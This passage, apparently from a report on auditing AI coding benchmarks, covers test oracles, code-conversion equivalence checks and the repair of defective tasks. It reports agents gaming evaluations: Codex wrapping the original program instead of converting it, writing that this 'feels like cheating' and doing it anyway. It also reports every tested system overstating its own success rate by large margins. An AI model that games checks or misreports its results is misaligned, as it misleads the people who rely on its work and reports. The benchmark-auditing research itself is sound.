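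### Requirements that the instruction does not state

Developers often leave out requirements that they expect any competent reader to infer. If a patch misses one of these, the patch or the instruction could be at fault. If the auditor can quote a clause that states the requirement, TestJack counts every patch that violates it as wrong. If the requirement is only implied, TestJack checks how the models with passing runs handled it. When more than half of those models usually skip the requirement, TestJack calls it ambiguous, attributes the problem to the instruction, and does not refute runs for skipping it.

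Yao and colleagues applied this rule to the tests from the cheaper variant. They found at least one ambiguous requirement in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, 3 of the 13 SkillsBench tasks and both SWE-Marathon tasks.

One DeepSWE task is to add alerts to Updo, a program that monitors websites. After a site goes down, the program counts it as recovered once a set number of checks in a row succeed, then returns a report that includes a counter of those successes. With two checks required, the reference patch resets the counter before creating the report and returns 0. All seven audited runs return 2. Either number makes sense, because the instruction doesn't say when to reset the counter, though one more sentence could have specified it.

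The rule works well here, but it can also excuse a mistake that many models make. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may recognize an implied requirement and still skip it, because their training doesn't reward behavior that no test checks. The rule would discard an implied requirement that only the best models meet, even though a benchmark may need such a requirement to distinguish those models from the rest.

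The rule also needs runs from several models, but the study used only GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so the share of models that skip a requirement can only be 0% or 100%. Yao and colleagues don't say how many of the full audit's 1,545 refutations depend on implied requirements. Counting only refutations where the auditor could quote the violated clause would give a more cautious estimate.

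### When the reference patch is wrong

TestJack assumes that the reference patch does everything the task requires. If it doesn't, TestJack discards any correct test that the reference patch fails. For example, the reference patch with the reversed Flipt operator described earlier would fail a test for the correct behavior, so TestJack could never refute a submission that copies the bug. A submission that implements the operator correctly fails the hidden tests, so TestJack doesn't audit it, because it audits only runs that pass.

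A wrong reference patch can also cause a correct submission to fail. If the auditor writes a test for SymPy's empty tuple and takes the expected output, `(,)`, from the reference patch, the reference patch passes and the agent's correct patch fails. Only the reviewer can reject this test, and it would have to notice that `(,)` isn't valid Python.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair badly made tasks. OpenAI found that such tasks are common in SWE-Bench Pro, although many have faulty tests or instructions rather than a faulty reference patch. The independent audit of DeepSWE found four tasks whose reference patch fails the hidden tests. Yao and colleagues consider such failures unlikely because benchmark developers check for them before release.

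Even a working reference patch is an imperfect standard because, as Jarmak points out, it may include unrelated changes or follow only one of several acceptable designs. When a new test fails on the reference patch, an auditor should find out why before discarding the test. TestJack's instructions require the audit agent to record any conflict between the reference patch and the problem statement as a finding about the task. Yao and colleagues don't say how many conflicts the agent recorded, although a list of them would show which reference patches need correcting.

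## Checking that converted code behaves like the original

Coding agents also convert working programs from one language or framework to another. The original program can serve as the test oracle, since running it gives the expected output for any input. Auditors therefore don't have to infer that output from a vague issue. A faithful conversion should match the original apart from rounding, so differences are easier to interpret than in differential testing of bug fixes, where two patches can behave differently and both be right.

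The auditor still has to choose which inputs to try and which results to compare, and a poor choice can hide a serious error.

### Two programs with the same loss

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures its error. The gradient determines the direction and size of each adjustment. Take a model with one weight, w, and the loss

L = (w − t)², where t = 0.5w.

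Suppose the original program treats t as a constant when it computes the gradient, as training programs often do when t is meant to act as a fixed target. The converted program leaves out that instruction, so t changes along with w. The original's gradient is 2(w − t). In the conversion, the loss is in effect 0.25w², and its gradient is 0.5w. Each program starts at w = 2 and subtracts 0.1 times its gradient:

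| | Original | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at w = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| w after one step | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Next loss | 0.81 | 0.9025 |

To find the error, the auditor has to compare the gradients or run both programs for at least one training step. Comparing the losses at more values of w would not reveal it, because the two formulas give the same loss at every w.

### T2J-Bench

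*Converted, Not Equivalent* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced T2J-Bench, in which agents convert whole programs from PyTorch to JAX. Both are frameworks for building neural networks. PyTorch code often changes stored values in place, while JAX code passes them from one function to the next, so an agent has to reorganize the program as well as translate it.

The benchmark's current version has 63 tasks covering 18 families of models. In 45 tasks the program trains a model, and in the other 18 tasks it runs a trained model to produce text. Each conversion gets a score from 0 to 1. OpenCode with Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of 20 combinations of agent software and model, at 0.676. The benchmark's own reference conversion scores 0.980.

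OpenCode's conversions usually had the right structure, averaging 0.927 on those checks, but scored lower on single computations (0.670) and longer runs (0.741). They scored higher on the training programs (0.747) than on the programs that run a model (0.499).

A simple comparison would often miss the errors. Song and colleagues sorted the failures of another agent, Claude Code with Opus 5. On average, the converted model's basic outputs or losses disagreed with the original's on only 2.7 tasks, while the generated text, or the stored state used to generate it, disagreed on 29.7.

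### Observational equivalence

Two programs can behave alike even if their code is organized differently, so Song and colleagues compare only what a user could observe from outside. Two programs are observationally equivalent if they agree on everything a fixed set of outside checks can observe, within stated tolerances. In the benchmark's first version, the evaluator sets five things in advance for each task:

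- Γ, a check that a program can be compared at all;
- X, a set of probes, each a limited interaction such as loading some data or training for a few steps;
- O, the artifacts that the probes must produce, such as losses and gradients;
- Δ, a measure of the distance between two artifacts;
- ε, the largest distance allowed for each kind of artifact.

Write S(R, x) for the artifacts that program R produces on probe x. If R crashes, never finishes, produces an infinite or undefined number, or omits a required artifact, then S(R, x) = ⊥, a symbol for failure. Any distance that involves ⊥ is infinite. A conversion R′ of the original program R passes if and only if

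Γ(R) = Γ(R′) = 1, and Δ(S(R, x), S(R′, x)) ≤ ε for every x in X.

Under the rule about ⊥, two crashes don't count as agreement. Every conversion of an original that crashes would therefore fail, so Song and colleagues first run each original and keep only those that produce all the artifacts and give stable results.

Under this definition, a verdict applies only to the chosen probes and artifacts. In the example with one weight, the conversion passes if the only artifact is the loss at w = 2, but fails if the evaluator adds the gradient as a second artifact.

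Observational equivalence is also weaker than equality because small differences can add up. If one conversion is within 0.02 of the original and a second is within 0.02 of the first, the second may differ from the original by as much as 0.04. An auditor should therefore compare every conversion with the original program, not with an earlier conversion.

### The three stages and their tolerances

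The first version of T2J-Bench applied the definition in three stages, and a conversion had to pass each one to reach the next:

1. **Spec** checks that the parameters, the format of the data and the public entry points match, so that the evaluator can compare the two programs.
2. **Numeric** compares the model's outputs, losses and gradients on a few examples, along with values specific to the training method.
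3. **Behavioral** trains both programs for a few steps from the same random seeds and compares the results.

The tasks covered three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) rewards the model for answers it generates. The evaluator supplied the PPO rewards so that both programs received the same ones.

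The tolerances depended on the number format. Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits per number, but bf16 keeps fewer digits, so it needs a looser tolerance for rounding error.

| Measure | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute and relative difference, at most | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Cosine similarity, at least | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| KL divergence, at most | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The evaluator applied it to the model's next-token predictions.

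The wrong gradient in the example would fail the Numeric stage, but not on cosine similarity, because gradients of 2 and 1 point in the same direction. An evaluator that didn't compare gradients could still catch the error in the Behavioral stage, where the next losses differ by 0.0925.

However, that depends on the step size. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the next losses would be about 0.980 and 0.990, and the absolute difference would not exceed 0.02 until the third step. A tolerance therefore has to suit the number and size of the steps, and submitting a deliberately wrong conversion can show whether it does.

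### Agents' reports of their own success

The first version had 45 tasks, covering 15 model families and the three training methods. Song and colleagues collected 355 attempts by eight systems. The two highest single-attempt pass rates were both for Claude Opus 4.7, at 28.9% in the researchers' own agent software and 26.7% in Claude Code. The difference is one task, and the Wilson interval for 13 passes out of 45 is 18% to 43%, so the results do not show which system was better.

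Interface checks alone would have overstated how many conversions behave like the original. Claude Code passed the Spec stage on 41 of the 45 tasks (91.1%), the highest rate of any system. Only 18 of those conversions passed the Numeric stage, and 12 of those also passed the Behavioral stage.

Song and colleagues also compared each system's own claims of success with the evaluator's verdicts. Every system overstated its success rate, by 66.6 to 97.8 percentage points. The largest gap must be Qwen3 Coder's, which passed no tasks and so must have claimed success on 44 of the 45. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that a system was better at judging its own work, because a system that passed 28.9% of the tasks could overstate its rate by at most 71.1 points. All the systems claimed success on at least two-thirds of the tasks, and their claims were nearly useless for telling good conversions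 from bad ones.

Using more tokens did little to help. Token use per attempt varied by a factor of 4.7 across systems, but pass rates varied by a factor of only 2.2. Song and colleagues think the main problem is that the agents tested the wrong things.

An agent that writes its own tests can repeat its mistakes in them. For example, a PyTorch program may return an object with named fields, while the conversion returns only the list of numbers inside. The agent's test might compare only the numbers and pass, but other code that looks up a field by name will crash.

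For the current version, Song and colleagues built TwinHarness to reduce this problem. It calls the original and converted code in the same way, records which behaviors match, and passes the differences to the agent to fix. A separate agent then checks the result. TwinHarness has access only to what an ordinary agent can see, which excludes the benchmark's expected outputs.

With Opus 5, TwinHarness raised Claude Code's score from 0.649 to 0.723. Two more rounds of ordinary work cost about as much but raised the score only to about 0.66. A second ordinary round lowered OpenCode's score from 0.676 to 0.628, with 22 conversions getting worse and seven improving. Agents apparently need a comparison with the original to determine whether a change has helped.

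### Similarity scores instead of tolerances

Two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A tight tolerance can therefore reject a correct conversion, while a loose one can accept a wrong one. In the current version, Song and colleagues replaced most of the pass-or-fail comparisons with similarity scores. For two single numbers a and b, the score is

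1 − 2|a − b| / (|a| + |b|),

with a minimum of 0. For two arrays, such as full sets of gradients, they combine direction and size:

√(cosine similarity × (1 − ‖a − b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖))),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector. Correct conversions score about 0.999 on a single computation.

These scores remove the cutoff but can be high even when the conversion is wrong. If a bug halves every gradient, the array score is √(1 × 2/3), or about 0.82. For the same bug, the formula for single numbers gives the overall size of the gradients a score of only 1/3. The benchmark then averages each result with those of other checks, so one serious bug may have little effect on the total.

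The total score is a weighted average of the numeric and behavioral scores, multiplied by the share of structural checks passed. OpenCode's 0.676 therefore does not mean that 67.6% of its conversions were correct. Comparing it with the first version's 28.9% would not show how much agents had improved either, because the tasks, models and grading rules all changed.

An all-or-nothing rule, which requires a conversion to pass every check, would fail even the reference conversion on 11 of the 63 tasks, all of them training programs. Either the reference has errors in those tasks or some checks are too strict. Publishing both the average score and the number of tasks with no failed checks would let readers see partial progress without mistaking it for complete success.

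The current version also grades speed. The evaluator sets a time limit based on the original's running time, and a conversion that exceeds it gets zero on the affected check. This makes sense for programs that train or run large models, where slow code may be unusable. But a low score can then reflect slow code rather than wrong results, so the auditor needs separate results for correctness and speed.

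### Running the same outside tests on both programs

Auditors can avoid most questions about tolerances when a program communicates through text. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 real projects that run from the command line or answer web requests. An agent rewrites each project in another language. The evaluator then gives both versions the same commands or requests and compares their responses.

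The 11,616 tests come from the projects' existing test suites. Li, Ahmed and colleagues removed tests that depend on the original code's internal details and kept only those the original code passes. They hid the tests from the agents.

Running one outside suite on both programs is less risky than translating the original's unit tests into the new language, because translation can weaken the tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) examined suites that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had translated from C++ to Rust. On average, the translated suites caught about as many mutants (deliberate errors) as the originals. But they caught fewer in 55% of projects, and in the worst case the drop was nearly 70%.

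Li, Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two models from late 2025, in four agent setups. The average share of tests passed fell sharply with the size of the original:

| Lines of code | Projects | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 7 | 66.9% |
| Over 50,000 | 11 | 15.3% |

The 15.3% is the average share of tests passed, not the share of projects that agents converted successfully. No conversion of a large project passed more than 51.5% of its tests, so if success required passing every test, the success rate for these projects would be zero.

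Many agents stopped long before finishing the conversion. Codex, for example, wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines. The number of passing tests does not distinguish an unfinished conversion from a complete one with subtle errors.

The number of failed tests also doesn't show how many bugs there are. OpenCode with Opus 4.5 wrote 3,241 lines of Go to replace tokei, a program that counts lines of code. An off-by-one error in the counting made 96% of the tests fail. A conversion of charcoal-cli, a Git tool, passed only 0.5% of the tests because of a syntax error, while OpenCode with GPT-5.2 passed 99.5%.

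RepoMod-Bench's tests can't inspect a program's internals, so they suit software whose results appear in its output. They would work poorly for the training example, where two programs can print the same loss and then learn differently. T2J-Bench can examine gradients, but its evaluator needs special code to extract them. Li, Ahmed and colleagues left out libraries and programs with graphical interfaces because the same test could not run unchanged in every language.

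### Inputs that nobody tried

Even a good set of tests covers only some of the possible inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give a formula for the risk. If a program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the chance that it passes k independent random tests is

(1 − ε)ᵏ.

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Tests that target unusual cases can be much more likely to catch the error.

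The number of tests in RepoMod-Bench varies widely between projects. Hugo has 74, or about one for every 1,650 lines of original code. Lightning CSS, which processes the style rules of web pages, has 1,779, or one for every 35 lines. Passing every test would therefore be much stronger evidence that the converted code behaves like the original for Lightning CSS than for Hugo.

A fuzzer, which automatically generates many inputs, can fill some of the gaps, but it needs the same safeguards against invalid inputs as EvalPlus. *MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tests tend to miss conversion errors, while fuzzers tend to raise false alarms.

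Ibrahimzada and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to compare two functions, write tests for suspected differences, run those tests and reach a verdict. They applied it to 2,219 pairs of functions that earlier tools had translated and checked. The new tool and the earlier checks agreed on 72.8% of the pairs where both gave a verdict. The researchers investigated disagreements by hand and found the new tool right in 60.7% of cases.

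If that share applies to all the disagreements, at least 11% of the new tool's verdicts and 16% of the earlier ones were wrong, not counting cases where both made the same mistake. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a newer model might do better. A verdict from such a tool still can't replace an input on which the two programs visibly differ.

To test the checks, Song and colleagues put bugs into the reference versions of the programs that run a model, and 84% of the checks caught at least one. This figure is not the share of bugs that the evaluator caught, which would be more useful for estimating how often incorrect code passes.

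They also list behavior that their checks do not cover. For models that handle images, the evaluator does not fully test how an image affects the predicted text. For the one model that also accepts audio, it checks only that the audio code exists. A high score is therefore weak evidence that either feature works.

### Results that vary between runs

Training involves random choices, such as the order of examples, and some operations on graphics chips do not round the same way every time. If two runs of the original code give different results, an auditor can't expect the converted code to match either one exactly.

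Fixed random seeds remove some of the variation, but PyTorch and JAX may generate different random numbers from the same seed, so some starting weights will differ. When Song and colleagues check the code after the first training step, they therefore avoid comparing the size of gradients that depend on those weights.

For longer training, they run the original code several times and measure how much the final loss on held-out examples varies between runs. A conversion gets full credit if its loss falls within that range. Setting the range from the gap between the original and a known JAX conversion would be a mistake, because a bug in that conversion would widen the range and let other conversions with the same bug get full credit.

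The reliability of the range depends on the number of repeated runs. Two or three runs could easily miss much of the original's variation, and a correct conversion could then be penalized for falling outside the range. Auditors should publish how many runs they used.

Generated text needs a different comparison because, when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and possibly everything after it. Song and colleagues therefore score the probabilities of the next token rather than requiring every token to match. They also grade everything on one type of graphics chip, Nvidia's H100, so hardware differences don't affect the comparison, but the results don't show how well the conversions work on other chips.

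### Bugs in the original

An equivalence check treats the original's bugs as correct behavior, so it passes a conversion that copies a bug and can fail one that fixes it. A faulty reference patch causes the same problem for TestJack.

Penalizing a bug fix is reasonable if the task asks for an exact replacement, since other software may depend on the old behavior. RepoMod-Bench tells agents to write a "drop-in replacement" that matches even error messages and unusual cases. If the instruction asks only for a working version in another language, the penalty is harder to defend.

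If the auditor traces a difference to a bug in the original, the benchmark can explicitly require the old behavior or drop the test. Requiring the old behavior makes sense only if an agent could tell from the instruction that it must keep such bugs.

### Conversions that call the original

The easiest way to match a C program's behavior in Go is to write a few lines that pass every command to the original program. This wrapper would pass any test of observational equivalence because it behaves exactly like the original, even though none of the code has been converted.

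Li, Ahmed and colleagues saw this in an early experiment with ten projects, when their instructions did not yet forbid it. Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but for five projects it had written wrappers around the original. For two more it relied on outside libraries or copied an existing project, which left three genuine conversions. Claude Code attempted genuine conversions of nine projects and scored lower.

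In the log for jq, a tool that processes data files, Codex wrote that a full conversion would be a large task and that running the existing program "feels like cheating". It then built the wrapper anyway.

Li, Ahmed and colleagues added an explicit ban to the instructions and report that the shortcuts stopped. A ban works only if the agent complies or someone detects violations. Song and colleagues instead grade each conversion on a machine without PyTorch, the original modeling libraries or a network connection. Agents may use PyTorch while they work, but a conversion that still needs it will fail during grading.

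Removing the original doesn't stop an agent from copying someone else's conversion. Hugo and jq are public projects, and a Go version of jq already exists. RepoMod-Bench leaves the network open for package downloads, so an auditor would also need to check where the converted code came from.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can show that a program is correct on every input, not just the tested ones. The proof needs a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a model writes the proof, and a small program checks each step. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should include tasks that require such proofs. They use Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs.

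They wrote specifications for six bugs in SWE-bench projects that the projects' own tests had missed. One is in SymPy's function for generating derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original position. The function compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement because its items differ from the sorted copy, [0, 1], in both positions.

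The Lean specification requires that, for every list, any rearrangement the function accepts differ from that list at every position. The fixed code satisfies this. Amrollahi and colleagues used the list [1, 0] to prove that the old code does not.

An equivalence check would not have helped here, because an agent's faithful conversion of the old version of SymPy would have made the same mistake. An independent specification can expose a bug that the original and the conversion share.

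The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. A function that rejects every rearrangement would satisfy the derangement specification, because it never accepts a bad one. Amrollahi and colleagues deliberately left the specification incomplete because they wanted to distinguish the old code from the fix, not describe the whole function. A benchmark would need a fuller specification, and experts would have to review it much as they now review tests.

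The median length of the six specifications is only 28 lines, but the researchers chose them for clarity from about 20 attempts, and they describe small parts of each project. The proofs apply to a Lean model of the Python code, so someone also has to check that this conversion behaves like the original code.

Proving the programs correct was harder than writing them. Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 189 single-function tasks in Verina, a Lean benchmark, and it wrote 142 programs that passed the tests. It had up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct and up to 50 to find a counterexample. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, leaving 113 undecided. On VeriBench, which has 153 generally harder tasks, 60 of its programs passed the tests, and it proved only one of them correct.

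The researchers accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. Counting only proved programs as solved would have lowered the model's score on Verina from 75% to 15%, probably mostly by failing correct programs. Newer models should find more proofs, which would reduce this problem, but good specifications would still be needed.

The specification for a conversion only has to state that the two programs give the same output for every input. Proving this requires a mathematical model of both languages and, for numerical programs, a limit on how far rounding can push the results apart. T2J-Bench's training programs have about 4,000 lines each and call large libraries. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, the tools for proving things about programs with many files, changing state or parallel operations are still under development. Today, it is more practical to require a proof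 for a small function that only turns an input into an output.

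## Repairing or removing defective tasks

Once reviewers have confirmed that a task is defective, the benchmark's maintainers can rewrite the instruction, change the tests, fix the grading files (the scripts and test lists the harness uses) or drop the task. The choice determines what they can still do with older results:

| Change | What happens to older results |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the instruction | Agents have to attempt the task again, because they would now read a different request. |
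| Change the tests | Maintainers can regrade saved patches, since the agents never saw the tests. |
| Fix the grading files | Maintainers can regrade saved patches. |
| Drop the task | Anyone with the results for each task can recalculate the score on the remaining tasks. |

Dropping tasks can change a score a lot. Suppose an agent solved 585 of 731 tasks, or 80%. If the maintainers drop 89 tasks, of which the agent had solved only 20, its score rises to 565 out of 642, or 88%, even though it solved no additional tasks.

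The version numbers of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, show which results are still comparable. Since version 4.0, a change in the first number means agents must run again, for example because a prompt or time limit changed. A change in the second means old runs need regrading, and a change in the third means old results remain valid. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has fewer tasks, edited instructions and no network access for the agent, so by this rule it is a new major version, and its scores aren't comparable with those on the original.

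Repairing a benchmark's tasks may change agents' scores more than their rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) compared 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which differ in 28 of the 89 tasks. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks even when the grading is fair.

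### From 731 tasks to 642

In October 2026, three months after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI released the repaired V2. Dan and colleagues describe four stages of work:

1. They repaired 40 task images, some because the reference patch contained test files and others because the instruction didn't follow the standard template.
2. An automated audit flagged 387 tasks, mainly to check whether instructions and tests agreed and whether agents could cheat. Engineers revised the tasks in batches until about 700 of the 731 passed the audit.
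3. Two more audits flagged 200 tasks, and engineers ruled on every flag.
4. A final review went through the whole set again.

It is unclear how many of the second stage's revisions survived, because the released version has edited instructions for only 167 tasks.

The third stage combined an audit of the task files with an audit of failed runs. In the task-file audit, a language-model agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch, without running anything. It looked for contradictions, leaked details, requirements that appear only in the tests, and changed behavior that no test covers. A person reviewed its findings, and 161 tasks were flagged.

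For the audit of failed runs, four agent setups attempted every task. A language model then reviewed each failure and classified its cause as the agent or the task. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the file audit had missed. Some defects are hard to see until a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the review, or about two hours per flagged task. They had to cite the file and line that supported each decision. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, 26 of which had been wrongly flagged as having instructions that gave away the solution. They set aside 73 tasks that needed fixes to the tests, data files, harness or image. The team later removed 16 tasks it had already repaired, which brought the total discarded to 89.

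The table counts each task once, under the defect that its main edit addresses.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction gives away solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Weak tests | 1 | 33 |
| Harness or environment defect | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
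| Total | 391 | 89 |

Most of the repairs came from the final review, which edited 340 tasks, usually changing only their grading files. It also made 94 of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements, usually by adding an exact value, string, order or function signature to the instruction. The third-stage audits had flagged only 17 of the 340 tasks, so auditors who read only the tasks that an automated tool flags would have left at least 77 tasks with unstated requirements unrepaired.

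### What a repaired instruction may say

The engineers required each instruction to describe every new behavior that the hidden tests check, without telling the agent how to produce it. They didn't edit tests to match an instruction or rewrite a correct instruction to match a wrong test. They dropped one task, for example, because its instruction says that a function receives an `Element`, while the test passes it a `Document`.

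The rule also requires cutting instructions that are too specific. A task from the email service Tutanota originally required the agent to change the error handling around the `aes256Decrypt` call in a particular function. The repaired version specifies only which error the application must report when decryption fails.

A task from Vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerable software, has the opposite problem. The agent has to make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name Vuls can't read, and requires the list to show `Sample`. The reference patch gets this name by removing `.app` from the folder name.

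The original instruction was to keep names exactly as returned, apart from trimming spaces, with no mention of removing the extension. Two of the agent setups reasonably used the folder name and reported `Sample.app`, and no run on the original version passed.

The repaired instruction says to use the name of the enclosing folder "with its .app extension removed" and to leave unreadable fields empty. It specifies the output and leaves the method to the agent. The test and the reference patch are unchanged, and all five systems tested on the new wording solved the task.

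Dan and colleagues report instruction repairs to 27 tasks. Every agent setup had failed 18 of these tasks before the repairs, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

### Having a second engineer solve the task

People who know what a test checks can easily overlook a gap in the instruction. The team therefore gave each edited instruction to a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. They included the edit in the release only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

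Success shows that the instruction is sufficient for one reader. If a share q of competent engineers would write a solution that the tests accept, the chance that k independent engineers all pass is

qᵏ.

An instruction that misleads half of all engineers has a 50% chance of passing a check by one engineer, 25% with two and 12.5% with three. The check also can't detect weak tests, and it is easier to pass when the instruction gives away the solution.

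SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro, edited 102 tasks and checked the edits by having models attempt them. Model runs are cheaper than human testers, but a model may have memorized the published fix and pass even if the instruction is still incomplete, so a person who has never seen the task can test the wording better.

Dan and colleagues say that a second engineer verified every revised instruction this way, but they don't mention the check when describing the final review, which changed 116 instructions.

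### Scores on the repaired benchmark

| System | All 642 tasks | 51 Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
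| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks. Each task was solved by at least one frontier system, so probably none is impossible, although models may have memorized some of the fixes.

The Hard split is meant to separate systems that score almost the same on the full set. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it. Expert reviewers removed three of the 54 candidates. GPT-6 Astra solved about 576 of the other 591 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 579, but Astra solved 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini only 30.

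That gap may exaggerate the difference. Choosing tasks because certain models failed them lowers those models' scores on the resulting set, partly because some of the failures were bad luck. If Gemini was one of the five families, some of the tasks were included because Gemini failed them. Rerunning every system would remove the effect of luck, but the selection would still favor models that weren't used to choose the tasks.

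The split is also small. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 51 tasks, which gives a Wilson interval of 79% to 96%, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the split doesn't separate the top four systems. The final review edited 39 of the 51 instructions after the team had chosen the tasks, so some tasks may have seemed hard only because their original instructions left something out.

### Weak tests that remain

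The engineers wrote no new tests. The only strengthened test, in a task from the remote-access tool Teleport, gained a single assertion. When reviewers noticed that a task's tests were too weak, they usually discarded the task. One discarded task asks for a cache, a store of recent results, in Flipt. Its tests cover only error cases, so a patch passes even if its cache never saves or finds anything.

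Weak tests that nobody flagged are still in V2. The audit of failed runs couldn't find them, and the file audit looked for changed behavior that no test exercises, so it didn't cover tests that run the code without properly checking the result. The repair classified 34 tasks as having weak tests, about half as many as OpenAI's engineers had listed. TestJack refuted 29% of one model's passing runs on the original benchmark. That figure is uncertain, but V2 uses almost the same tests.

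This matters more now that scores are so high. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, so at most 0.6% of its runs can be false failures, and nearly all the remaining error must come from false passes. If a tenth of its passing patches were wrong, it would have solved only about 90% of the tasks.

Discarding a defective task avoids a wrong grade but also changes what the benchmark measures. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 of the 28 defective tasks were rated hard. If defects in SWE-Bench Pro are also concentrated in hard tasks, discarding the defective tasks makes the benchmark easier. Maintainers can check for this by comparing the discarded and remaining tasks by project, language and size of the reference patch.

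Scale AI repaired its own benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that the result is sound. It openly reported changing or removing 66% of the tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI had called broken. Outsiders should still check the tasks it left alone. If independent engineers read 50 of the 251 tasks that received no specific repair and found no defects, the upper bound of the Wilson interval for the share of defective tasks would be about 7%.

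### Whether to change the tests

Dan and colleagues argue that loosening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. Their rule of leaving tests alone also means patches that passed before will still pass. It can't introduce new false failures, which are a serious risk when people or models add tests.

Buchanan and colleagues argue instead for loosening overly strict tests, which keeps a task as difficult as its writer intended. Stating everything the grader expects in the instruction would reveal part of the solution. They changed only the tests in two Terminal-Bench tasks, `polyglot-c-py` and `polyglot-rust-c`, and average pass rates rose from 5% to 80% and 67%. This suggests that agents had already been writing valid solutions that the original tests rejected.

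In practice they used both methods. They edited the tests in 11 tasks and the instructions in 11, with four tasks in both groups.

Snorkel AI, which makes the competing benchmark *Senior SWE-Bench*, has a related objection to long instructions. It reproduces a SWE-Bench Pro instruction of about 6,000 characters that mentions about 39 names from the code. People rarely write requests like that to an experienced engineer. Tasks in *Senior SWE-Bench* have short, informal instructions, and an agent follows expert-written procedures to adapt the tests to each submission. The short instructions are more realistic, but the grade then depends on whether the agent writes fair tests.

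The better repair depends on whether the disputed detail matters to users. If an application has to show names without `.app`, the instruction should say so. If either form would do, the test should accept both, and the maintainers could then regrade old patches instead of running the agents again. They should check a loosened test against wrong patches as well as correct ones, since it may now accept some of the wrong ones.

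Auditing tools can help find instructions that need clarifying. TestJack sets aside tests that depend on an ambiguous requirement, and Yao and colleagues point out that each of these tests shows where the instruction is unclear.

### Repairing a benchmark that agents have nearly solved

Developers often replace a benchmark with a harder one when the best agents approach 100%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead repaired CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent gets the code and data from a published research paper and must reproduce particular results. Its 45 tasks are graded by comparing answers, without hidden tests.

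Researchers used a language model to search the logs of strong agents, then checked the flagged runs and all the failures by hand. Fifteen tasks had errors, such as a wrong reference answer or a dataset no longer online. In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, an agent could find the answer without reproducing the result. One such task was to give the label of the blue line in a chart, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default color order.

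They decided whether to edit or remove a task by comparing the agent's grade with what it had done. They edited the question or the grading if the agent had worked correctly but failed, and removed the task if it had passed by reading an existing answer or guessing. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, which left 39.

Weaker agents had rarely exposed these defects, because many failed while installing the software. One task's code had given the same answer in three runs during the benchmark's construction. Later, several agents failed the task without making any visible mistake, so the researchers ran the code twice more and found that its answer varied.

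The benchmark was still easy after the repair. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and several others solved 38. But Nadgir and colleagues could still compare the agents in other ways, such as by cost. Two configurations both scored 97.4%, although one cost about 60% less to run. Dan and colleagues make a similar case for SWE-Bench Pro V2. They add that developers can use its nearly solved tasks as a regression test, because a failure on a task that every recent system solves deserves investigation. Terminal-Bench's maintainers, by contrast, removed two tasks from version 4.0 because all the latest models solved them every time.

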